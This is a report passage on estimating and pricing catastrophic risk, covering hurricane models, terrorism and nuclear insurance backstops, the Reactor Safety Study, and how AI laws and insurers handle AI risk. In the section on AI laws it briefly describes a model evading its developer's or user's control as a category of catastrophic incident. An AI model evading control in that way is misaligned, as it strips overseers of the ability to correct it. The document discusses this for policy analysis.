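The commission has accepted models from six organisations under its 2023 standards, and it doesn't require the models' estimates to agree. Each simulation's random error must be below 2.5 percent of the estimated loss in each county, but this only ensures that the company has simulated enough years. Two models can meet that limit and still give very different losses because they make different assumptions about storms or buildings.

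Such differences are well within the uncertainty of the historical record. At 0.63 a year, about 67 major hurricanes would have struck the United States from 1900 to 2006. If they arrive independently at a constant rate, the usual 95 percent margin of error on a count of 67 is about 16, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.8 a year. The uncertainty is much greater for a single county, which may have had one major hurricane in a century or none.

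One of the accepted models is public. Researchers from around Florida unveiled it in 2006, and Florida International University presented it as a way for regulators to judge whether the rate increases insurers request are appropriate. In 2007 the speaker of the Florida House, Marco Rubio, asked the commission to compare it with four private models, according to Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's Report To Speaker Rubio* (2007). The commission warned in its report that results would vary between models.

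Clark, who did more than anyone to persuade insurers to use catastrophe models, came to think that insurers trusted the models too much. In 2010 she told St. John bluntly, "They're models. They're wrong." A year later, in Claims Journal's *P/C Industry Depends Too Much on Catastrophe Models, Says Pioneer Clark* (2011), she still considered the models a great tool for managing risk but worried that they had too much influence.

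## Terrorism and AI insurance: risks that insurers decline to price

Insurers who distrusted their hurricane models could still sell hurricane cover because they had a century of storm records to draw on. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers covered terrorism at no extra charge because they thought the risk was negligible. After the attacks, many refused to cover it at all, saying that nobody could estimate how often attacks would happen. In 2026 insurers were adding AI exclusions to ordinary business policies. Insurers can exclude a risk they believe is real, as they did with terrorism once they began to take it seriously.

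### What makes a risk insurable

GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, lists four common conditions for an insurable risk (GAO 2006). Insurers need enough similar past events to predict future losses. The loss must be definite and measurable in money, it must happen by chance, and it must not be catastrophic for the insurer. GAO found that nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks generally fail most or all of these conditions.

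The conditions aren't absolute. Insurers have covered satellites despite having little past experience of them, because they knew what a lost satellite would cost.

The last condition depends on whether losses occur together. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 claim in a year. The expected total is $10 million. If the claims are independent, the total will almost always fall between $7 million and $13 million, so the insurer needs only a few million dollars in reserve.

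If one event triggers either all the claims or none, the expected total is still $10 million, but in one year out of a hundred the insurer owes $1 billion. It must have that money available every year. If investors want an extra 5 percent a year for putting $1 billion at risk, that adds about $50 million to the cost. The premium for each policy rises from a little over $1,000 to about $6,000, although the chance of a claim is 1 percent in both cases.

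### Prices for ambiguous risks

Insurers also charge more when experts disagree about the probability. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports a survey of underwriters, who decide whether to offer cover and at what price. They set premiums for a $1 million loss. The best estimate of its probability was always 1 percent, so the expected loss was $10,000. In some cases, experts disagreed widely about the probability, or the loss could be anywhere from nothing to $2 million.

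| What underwriters were told | Unnamed risk | Earthquake | Leaking underground tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability and loss both known | $15,900 | $19,600 | $17,500 |
| Probability disputed, loss known | $24,400 | $23,300 | $27,000 |
| Probability known, loss uncertain | $17,900 | $23,800 | $24,400 |
| Probability disputed, loss uncertain | $27,000 | $29,400 | $32,300 |

(The premiums in the first two columns are converted from the paper's figures for cover per dollar of premium.) Underwriters were told to leave out expenses and profit, yet every premium was well above $10,000. Inferring the probability of a leak from the highest premium would give 3.2 percent instead of 1 percent. The survey was hypothetical, and only 43 of the 190 companies approached took part.

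A separate survey asked actuaries about risks that combine ambiguity with losses that occur together. The actuaries priced a warranty on 100,000 computers, covering a part that cost $100 to repair. At a 1 percent chance of failure, the expected cost was $1 per computer.

| Median price per computer | Parts fail independently | All parts fail or none do |
|---|---|---|
| Probability known | $1.05 | $1.22 |
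| Probability ambiguous | $2.00 | $11.11 |

Each median comes from only about 14 to 22 actuaries, but the jump to $11.11 is large. When all the parts fail or none do, only the average probability should matter, so a dislike of large losses can't explain why ambiguity raised the price ninefold. All six actuaries who refused to insure the risks described to them had been given ambiguous probabilities.

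Some of the extra charge for ambiguity may be reasonable. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 American insurance professionals to price a $100,000 loss. Compared with cases where two modelling firms agreed on a probability of 1 percent, one-year premiums were on average 25 percent higher when the firms agreed only on a range of 0.5 to 2 percent, and 30 percent higher when one firm said 0.5 percent and the other said 2. But the average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, so an insurer who gave both figures equal weight would charge 25 percent more without any dislike of ambiguity. The paper's adjustment for this deducts an expected loss of $1,125, but 1.25 percent of $100,000 is $1,250, so its evidence for ambiguity aversion is weaker than it appears.

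Interviews reported by Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that reinsurers would probably still offer cover, perhaps at a higher price, if experts disagreed about the probability or the risk was unfamiliar. They tended to refuse at any price if they suspected that they were missing something important or couldn't tell how good their information was. AI catastrophe raises both kinds of doubt, because experts disagree about it and AI developers know far more about their unreleased systems than an insurer does.

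### Terrorism after September 2001

Before the September 11 attacks, standard American business policies covered terrorism at no extra premium, according to Wharton Risk Center's *TRIA after 2014* (2014). The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion. In GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2002), an official told Congress that insurers were withdrawing because they believed they could not estimate the frequency or size of future losses.

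Reinsurers were the first to stop covering terrorism, since regulators didn't control their contracts and many of those came up for renewal in January 2002. Ordinary insurers then faced the whole loss from any attack. They needed permission from state regulators to exclude terrorism, and 45 states had approved a standard exclusion by 22 February. It applied to attacks that caused more than $25 million in damage or 50 serious casualties. In nearly all states, insurance for workplace injuries still had to cover every cause, including terrorism. Some large property owners went without terrorism cover, and others accepted very limited cover at high prices.

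#### The federal backstop

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. The Act cancelled existing exclusions and required insurers to offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as their other cover. It did not set a price, and customers could decline the cover. In return, the government promised to pay part of insurers' losses from any attack that the Treasury certified as terrorism.

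*The Long-Term Availability and Affordability of Insurance for Terrorism Risk* (2014), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, gives the example of an insurer that collects $1 billion in relevant premiums and loses $400 million in an attack. Under the 2010 rules, the insurer would have paid the first $200 million, a deductible of 20 percent of its premiums, and the government would have paid 85 percent of the rest, or $170 million. Under the 2004 rules, the government would have paid $270 million. The law also caps losses under the programme at $100 billion a year, above which neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductible have to pay.

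The backstop limited how much insurers could lose from an attack. They still had only a poor estimate of how likely one was, but they could offer cover and survive being wrong.

Congress intended the programme to be temporary, but renewed it in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. It has never paid a claim. When it briefly lapsed in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had filed in advance took effect automatically, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation* (2026), from Senator Crapo's office. By then insurers had sold terrorism cover for 12 years, but they still weren't willing to rely on their own estimates.

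The current programme expires at the end of 2027. The Senate voted on 28 September to extend it until 2034 (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). The House had passed a different version in June, and scheduled another vote on terrorism insurance for 8 December (Newsroom America, *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings and Procurement*, 2026).

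#### Severity without frequency

Modelling companies soon offered to estimate terrorism losses. Insurance Journal's *New AIR Estimation Model Helps Insurers Price Terrorism Risk* (2003) describes a model with three parts. The first estimated how often attacks of each size would happen. The second used a database of more than 300,000 structures to map how much insured property stood near possible targets. The third calculated the damage from an attack the user specified, such as a bomb or an air crash.

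An insurer can use the map and the damage calculation without knowing the probability of an attack. If a truck bomb outside a certain tower would cost the company $900 million and it can afford to lose only $300 million, it should insure fewer buildings nearby. Engineers can also check part of the calculation, because a bomb's effect on a building doesn't depend on who set off the bomb.

Estimates of how often attacks happen have a much weaker basis. AIR Worldwide (2016) used the Delphi method to combine the opinions of a panel of counterterrorism specialists, many with experience in the FBI, the CIA or the Defense Department. Unlike hurricanes, terrorists also choose their targets and can react to defences. Lyon reports in *Modelling the unthinkable* that when AIR put Washington in its highest risk tier, the city's insurance regulator complained that such models were inherently unreliable.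 Macdonald (2010) summarises a later survey in which insurers called frequency the main hurdle in modelling terrorism.

Vendors were more confident. RMS's *Quantifying US Terrorism Risk* describes a model with more than 90,000 simulated attacks on 9,800 targets and argues that better models and more open information about counterterrorism had made it possible to quantify the risk. RMS had a commercial interest in that conclusion because it was selling the model. The number of simulations also doesn't help much in estimating how often attacks will happen, since a company can simulate 90,000 attacks without knowing whether to expect one a year or one a century.

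AI risk can be divided similarly, into the size of a loss and its probability. Officials can estimate how many people would lose power if an AI-driven attack disabled part of the grid, and prepare for that, without agreeing on the chance of an attack. This works less well for extinction, because the size of the loss is already known and the dispute is about its probability.

### The nuclear liability cap of 1957

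The terrorism programme had a precedent in nuclear power. In the 1950s insurers had no record of reactor accidents to work from and could not cover the largest losses that people feared. Electricity companies didn't want to build reactors without insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited liability for an accident to $560 million, of which private insurers covered $60 million and the government covered the rest. Insurers formed two pools to share their part.

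The scheme has since grown. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes three layers, in which insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government is responsible for anything beyond that. According to the paper, the scheme has earned the government modest net revenue and made insurers willing to take on more risk than they would have alone.

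The revenue is poor evidence that the government charged enough. Hurricane insurers also made money in Florida in the years before Hurricane Andrew. The act does show that a government can make a risk partly insurable without agreeing on its probability, if it decides who will pay for the largest losses. The act also means that people harmed by a sufficiently large accident depend on the government to compensate them.

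### AI exclusions in 2026

Many business policies still don't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports on a study that found most insurers' policies didn't mention it and there was no clear standard. Before 2001, many policies covered terrorism because they didn't mention it. Such silence can leave a customer covered, but it can also lead to a dispute with the insurer after a loss.

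In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of exclusions in force for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. No state-licensed insurer offered a product to replace the lost cover. By November, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions were spreading through general liability policies, which cover injury and damage to other people, and through policies for professional mistakes.

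Specialist AI policies exist, but Erin Kenneally, quoted in Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (2026), says most companies haven't bought one. She thinks insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it. Kenneally runs a company that aims to give underwriters the evidence to price AI risks, so she benefits if they see the lack of evidence as a problem.

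The exclusions could also leave ordinary uses of AI uninsured. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, points out that businesses already use AI to draft marketing material and screen job applicants. If a rejected applicant sues for discrimination, an insurer with a broad exclusion might refuse the claim because software helped to sort the applications. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

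Even ordinary losses from AI fit the conditions for insurability poorly. Companies replace their AI systems so often that last year's claims may be of little use in predicting next year's. Thousands of businesses may also rely on the same model, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. The actuaries who priced the computer warranty faced almost the same combination, an unclear probability and a part that might fail in every machine, and wanted to charge about 11 times the expected loss.

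None of this is evidence that insurers expect AI to cause a catastrophe. An insurer might exclude AI because it fears many discrimination claims, even if it thinks extinction is impossible.

### Proposals for compulsory cover and a public backstop

Several writers want governments to create a market for the AI risks that insurers have avoided. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes clear liability for AI developers and compulsory insurance, modeled on nuclear power. Insurers would then have a reason to study the risks and press developers to reduce them. Trout presents this as a supplement to regulation, which would become easier as the risks became clearer.

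*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recommends that developers of the most advanced models carry large amounts of insurance against specific catastrophic risks. Developers could not meet this requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer that a firm owns and that covers only that firm, because they could then in effect set their own premiums, and no outsider would have money at stake. The paper concedes that insurance works poorly where liability law works poorly, for example when the harm is spread thinly over many people or nobody can prove who caused it.

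Compulsory cover would fail if insurers still refused to sell it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore proposes layered cover like that for nuclear power, with the government paying for losses above what the industry can bear. This backstop would be in place before insurers withdrew, unlike the one for terrorism, which Congress created afterward. The government could demand something from the industry in return.

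Extinction is a harder case. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a fee according to the risk they create. The government would return the money to the industry to fund research that reduces the risk. It would never have to pay for an extinction, so in that case the fee works like a tax on dangerous development. The paper prefers this to Weil's proposal that courts add punitive damages for smaller accidents that suggest a greater danger, arguing that such accidents might be hard to find.

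Setting a fee proportional to the risk requires an estimate of the risk, and the paper's preference depends on accurate pricing. Officials who can't justify a 10 percent estimate to the public would have the same difficulty justifying a fee based on it. They could set a fee without claiming it was accurate, as governments do with many taxes, but developers would then have less reason to accept it as a measure of the danger they pose.

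### Would a premium reveal the probability?

Supporters of insurance often say that markets combine scattered information. An insurer also has a better reason to be careful than someone who announces a p(doom), because it loses money if it charges too little. If insurers competed to cover AI catastrophes, their premiums might seem to provide the probability that forecasters can't agree on.

Suppose a developer buys $500 million of cover, and the insurer estimates a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster that uses up the whole policy. The expected annual payout is $5 million. If investors again want 5 percent for the money at risk, that adds $25 million, so the premium is about $30 million a year. Anyone who divided the premium by the cover would conclude that the annual chance of disaster was 6 percent, when the insurer's estimate was 1 percent.

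The insurer also has no reason to consider how far the damage exceeds $500 million, since it pays the same for a $1 billion disaster as for a $1 trillion one. No policy pays out after extinction, so an insurer that came to believe there was also a 10 percent chance of extinction that year should not raise the premium. At best, the premium would reflect the risk of disasters that leave courts, insurers and claimants in place.

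Past premiums were often poor guides to probability. Insurers charged nothing extra for terrorism until September 2001. Kunreuther and colleagues cite an estimate that American state funds covering leaking tanks in effect charged a tenth of what commercial insurers would have charged for similar risks. Competition corrects such errors slowly when losses are rare, as Karen Clark had seen with hurricane insurers in the 1980s.

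Premiums could be more useful for comparing developers. If an insurer offered two companies the same cover but charged one twice as much, the cost of capital and the policy limit would explain little of the difference. A regulator could ask what the insurer had found when it inspected them. The comparison would show which company an outsider with money at stake considered more likely to cause a survivable disaster, though it would still leave out extinction.

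## Nuclear reactors: a risk study disowned and later revived

When Congress capped liability for nuclear accidents in 1957, nobody could say how likely a serious one was. That year the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a study of the damage a major reactor accident could do. Some experts refused to estimate the probability because giving any number would suggest that the probability could be known. According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel 2016), the AEC tried again in 1965, and a contractor put the chance of a catastrophe between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would typically run for 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The AEC saw that these numbers were useless and did not publish the work.

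In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel, a critic of the AEC, asked to see it. The AEC refused but promised a new study, which it also wanted to use in advising Congress on the liability cap. It recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the study. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who approached Rasmussen, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

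Sixty people worked on the study over three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, published it that October as the *Reactor Safety Study*.

### Calculating an accident from its parts

American commercial reactors had by then run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without the fuel melting in any of them. This showed only that the meltdown rate was probably below 3 in 200, or about 1 in 67, per reactor-year, by the rule drug companies use for side effects they have never seen. To find out how far below, Rasmussen's team calculated the chance of a meltdown from how often pumps, valves and operators failed, since those failures were common enough for engineers to count.

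The study used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a problem, such as a broken pipe, and follows what could happen next, branching wherever a safety system might work or fail. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event tree.

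In a hypothetical reactor, a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. Any one of three emergency pumps can keep the core cool, and each pump fails 1 time in 100. If all three fail, the core melts, and the containment building around it then fails 1 time in 10.

| Event | If pumps fail independently | If 1 pump failure in 10 disables all three |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe breaks, per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
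| All three pumps then fail | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Core melts, per year | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |
| Core melts and containment fails, per year | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 million |

In the middle column, the chance that all three pumps fail is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100. In the last column, a technician may have serviced all three pumps wrongly, so the chance is about 1/100 × 1/10. A meltdown becomes a thousand times as likely, although each pump is as reliable as before. A fourth pump would divide the first estimate by 100 but hardly change the second. When several parts fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure, and such failures can easily account for most of the estimated risk. They are also the hardest part to estimate, because nobody can list every way one mistake, fire or flood might disable several systems together.

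### The comparison with meteorites

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. With the 100 reactors expected by 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance each year of a meltdown somewhere in the country. This was higher than many people in the industry had assumed, but the team also calculated that most meltdowns would kill nobody outside the plant.

The executive summary, which far more people read than the technical volumes, presented these results as comparisons. An American's yearly chance of dying was 1 in 4,000 from a car accident and 1 in 5 billion from a reactor accident. A hurricane would kill 1,000 or more people about once in 25 years. The chance that an accident at any of the 100 reactors would kill that many was 1 in a million a year, the same as for a meteorite.

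These comparisons counted only deaths soon after the accident. Further on, the summary estimated that an accident with a 1 in a million chance per reactor-year would cause about 170 extra cancers a year, most of them over a few decades. According to notes beneath the graphs, the probabilities for reactors might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, but the headline figures appeared without this warning.

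*The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), by the NRC's historian, says that AEC officials hoped the risk study's numbers would convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, and that the study's summary was more confident than the data justified.

### The Lewis review

In 1977 Representative Morris Udall complained to the NRC that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC appointed seven experts to review it, including former critics and former defenders, with the physicist Harold Lewis as chairman. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. The group could not tell whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study's uncertainty range, a factor of five, was too narrow.

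The reviewers' best example concerned the control rods that shut a reactor down. The chance that one rod fails to go in was about 1 in 10,000. If rods fail independently, the chance that three neighbouring rods all fail is 1 in a trillion. If 1 percent of single failures have a cause that stops all three, the chance is 1 in a million. It was unclear which figure was right, so the study used their geometric mean, the square root of their product, and got 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about 1 in 2 million, 500 times as high. The reviewers wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind."

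Lewis and colleagues found another example in the study's analysis of a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. The fire disabled many safety systems at once, and after five and a half hours the last four pressure-relief valves stopped working because the compressed air they ran on had run out. Rasmussen's team treated the timing as random and calculated a 63 percent chance that the valves would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next.

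Other errors overstated the risk. Workers at Browns Ferry saved the reactor by improvising, and the study gave operators little credit for improvisation. Because the errors ran in both directions, the reviewers would not say whether the total was too high. Lewis answered "That's exactly right" when the host of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* asked him whether the findings might be right with no way of measuring whether they were.

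Defenders of the study conceded much of this. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* compared the Lewis review with reviews by the electricity industry's research institute. It concluded that the study had probably overestimated the risk by a factor of 12, but also that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

Understating the uncertainty can also make the risk look smaller. The study summarized its results with medians, and when an estimate could be wrong by some factor in either direction, the average is higher than the median. Suppose the median is 1 in 20,000 and there is a 90 percent chance that the true rate is within a factor of k of it. Under the log-normal distribution the study used, the average is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln(k)/1.645. The average is about 1 in 12,000 if k is 5 and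 about 1 in 3,800 if k is 20. Expected harm depends on the average, so wider error bars would have justified spending more on safety even with the same median.

#### Subjective probabilities

The reviewers did not object to subjective probabilities, which the study needed to produce a total. They noted that racecourse odds are also subjective, yet match the results remarkably well over the long run. They cared more about whether people had experience of what they were judging. Engineers had estimated the chance of individual steps toward a meltdown that resembled failures they had seen, and nobody was asked to guess the overall chance. Lewis and colleagues saw a danger of very large errors only where there was no experience at all, as with the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel.

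Joe Carlsmith's estimate for AI has the same form, but its steps concern systems that don't exist yet. By the reviewers' standard, it would need "extra caution" at almost every step. Where data were lacking, the reviewers preferred upper and lower bounds to a single number. They still recommended using the trees to find out how an accident could happen.

One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, was more sceptical than the rest. He doubted the method could ever give high confidence that the risk was far below the upper limit set by experience, which in 1975 was 1 in 67.

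### Disowned in January, revived in March

The NRC accepted the review. In a statement that its chairman sent to Congress on 18 January 1979 (Hendrie, 1979), the commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. It also supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, the name for this kind of calculation. Staff could use the numbers to compare designs or types of accident, but not as the main basis for a decision.

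Most people missed that distinction. The Washington Post's headline was "'75 Report on Reactor Safety Is Called Unreliable by NRC". A senior official later recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff", who took it as a reason to avoid the method altogether.

On 28 March a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The pumps in a cooling circuit stopped, and the backup pumps didn't work because of a maintenance mistake. A relief valve then opened to let off pressure and stuck open. The control panel showed the valve as closed, so the operators didn't realise the reactor was losing cooling water, and they turned off pumps it needed. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

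Before 1975, safety work concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues later complained that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect this. Six months after that complaint, a small leak made worse by operators caused the accident at Three Mile Island. Rasmussen's study had analysed a reactor from a different manufacturer and had not predicted the exact sequence, but a regulator who acted on its ranking of dangers would already have been working on small leaks and operator errors.

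The accident gave much less support to the study's headline estimate, a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per reactor-year. American reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then, so the estimate implied about a 2 percent chance of a core melt in that time. Even at five times that rate, the upper end of the study's error range, the chance was only about 10 percent. One accident is some evidence that the estimate was too low, but it isn't enough to show that it was wrong. People nevertheless came to trust the method more, because investigators could check the study's account of how accidents happen against a real one.

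### Safety goals

The NRC had still not said how much risk it would allow. In May 1979 its advisory committee on reactor safety recommended setting numerical goals, and the presidential commission on Three Mile Island asked the agency to explain what it considered safe enough. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes the debate over the next seven years, including a two-year trial in which the NRC did not allow the goals to affect licences.

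The policy of 1986 begins in words. Nuclear power should add no significant risk to the life and health of people nearby, and should be no more dangerous to society than other ways of generating electricity. Two numbers then define success:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents.
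- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes.

The Reactor Safety Study had put an American's yearly chance of dying in an accident at 1 in 1,600. The NRC's first goal would limit the risk from a reactor to 0.1 percent of that, or about 1 in 1.6 million. The NRC chose 0.1 percent because people living near a plant would then have no special reason to worry about it. It applied the goals to average estimates of risk, not medians.

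The trial version had also included a goal of keeping the chance of a large core melt below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The commissioners dropped this goal from the final text and proposed that their staff examine a limit of 1 in a million for a large release of radioactivity. They worried that even meltdowns that killed nobody could force evacuations and destroy public confidence, but in the final policy they addressed that danger only by asking for "reasonable assurance" that severe core damage would not occur.

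#### Numbers alongside fixed margins

The goals do not replace the older rules. Designers must still assume that certain accidents happen, such as the rupture of a major pipe, and show that the reactor would survive them. Under a principle known as defence in depth, the plant must also have backup systems, a containment building and an emergency plan. An operator can't leave out the containment building even if a calculation puts the risk below the goal. The 1986 policy says that the goals are not meant to be the sole basis for licensing.

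In 1995 the NRC called for more use of probabilistic assessment "in all regulatory matters", as far as the methods and data allowed and in a way that complemented defence in depth. Guidance from 1998 explains how operators can use these assessments to support changes to a plant's licence. Regulators also use them to find gaps in the rules. The 1975 study identified a total loss of electrical power as an important danger, and the NRC issued a rule on it in 1988.

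This arrangement limits the damage a bad estimate can do, because the plant still has its containment building even if the calculated risk is ten times too low. The advisory committee acknowledged in 1987 that nobody could calculate risk precisely, but argued that regulators would make more consistent decisions with the estimates than without them.

### Predictions and accidents

Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis review, said four decades after the study that it had missed no important type of accident and that its frequency estimates were "more or less right". An NRC study of five plants, published in 1990 with 15 more years of data, got similar results, though it found the plants somewhat safer.

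The accident record is harder to interpret than that suggests. Reactors of the two types that Rasmussen's team studied have run for roughly 16,000 reactor-years worldwide. At the predicted rate of 1 core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, they would have had 0.8 on average. They have had four, one at Three Mile Island and three at Fukushima in 2011. (Chernobyl is not counted because its reactor was a different type.) If core melts were independent, the chance of four or more at that rate would be about 1 percent, and the prediction would look badly wrong.

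But the three meltdowns at Fukushima were not independent. The plant still had emergency power to cool its reactors after the earthquake, until a tsunami knocked it out. Counted by cause, there have been two accidents. If the study's estimate was right, the chance of at least two was about 19 percent, so the record is not very surprising. The estimate was also based on two American plants and was never meant to cover the Japanese coast. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues had listed tsunamis among the shared causes of failure, and they were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the study claimed. So the estimate was probably right to within a factor of ten, and its worst failure was of a kind they had warned about.

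Fukushima also exposed a gap in the NRC's goals, since more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes and neither of the two numbers measures that harm.

### The space shuttle

NASA had tried fault trees in the 1960s and moved away from them because the results were so uncertain, but it kept using numerical estimates. Before the shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, reported both figures and pointed out that the managers' figure meant a shuttle could fly every day for about 300 years with only one loss.

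Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of a loss by then was about 1 in 4,000 according to the managers' estimate and 22 percent according to the engineers'. The managers' estimate looked precise but lacked failure data to support it, while the engineers, who knew the parts, gave a rougher and much more accurate one. After the accident, NASA resumed probabilistic assessment and used it to estimate the shuttle's risk. By the last flight, in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or 1 in 68, so even the engineers had been slightly optimistic.

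## How AI laws and company reports describe risk

AI laws specify how much computing power brings a developer under the rules, how many deaths count as a catastrophe and how quickly a company must report an accident. But no AI law requires a developer to estimate the probability of a disaster, as nuclear engineers do for a core melt. Company reports mostly describe the likelihood of catastrophe with terms such as "very low".

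### Numbers in the laws

California enacted SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the European Union, developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, to show they comply with the AI Act. The table draws on the European act and code and on the texts of the American laws, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

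| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations |
| Annual revenue that brings extra duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| Harm that counts as catastrophic | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as California | No fixed figure |
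| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Wording for likelihood | "Foreseeable and material risk" | "Foreseeable and material risk" | Probability and severity, in words or numbers |

Both American laws limit catastrophic risk to three kinds of incident: a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. Neither law defines "foreseeable" or "material", so one developer might treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an incident as a catastrophic risk while another does not. The laws define severity precisely but leave likelihood to judgment. British doctors must make a similar judgment when they disclose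 any risk that a patient would consider significant.

An earlier version of New York's law set a higher threshold of 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. In everyday English, a disaster with a 10 percent chance of happening isn't probable. In March 2026, the governor signed amendments that adopted California's figures and wording instead.

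California's law also suggests why legislators prefer computing power and revenue to probabilities. From 2027, a state department must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Developers can plan how much computing power they will use, and auditors can check their revenue. A probability of catastrophe would meet neither criterion, because nobody knows it in advance and no outsider can confirm it.

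Developers must assess catastrophic risk and publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, though they choose those thresholds themselves. Large developers must also give the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. A company could include a probability, but the public might never see it because these summaries are exempt from public records requests.

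Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. This clause could even discourage developers from giving numbers. A cautious lawyer might prefer "low" to "10 percent", though the number would be hard to prove false.

The European rules come closest to requiring a probability. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the EU's code of practice tells companies to estimate both. But companies may express the result as a percentage range, a position on a risk matrix, or a word such as "moderate", so they can follow the code without giving a percentage.

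### Official assessments

The British government publishes numerical probabilities of disasters. Its 2023 National Risk Register sorts risks into five bands of likelihood, from below 0.2 percent to above 25 percent, and puts a pandemic at 5 to 25 percent over five years. It also assigns bands to the likelihood of terrorist attacks over two years. The register does not assign AI a band. It treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually weakens the economy or society, and describes it in words.

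A lack of data can't fully explain policymakers' reluctance to put numbers on AI catastrophe, since officials were willing to estimate the likelihood of terrorist attacks. They could do so because they had defined a specific scenario and time frame for each attack. They could likewise estimate, for example, the chance that an AI agent disables a regional power grid within two years.

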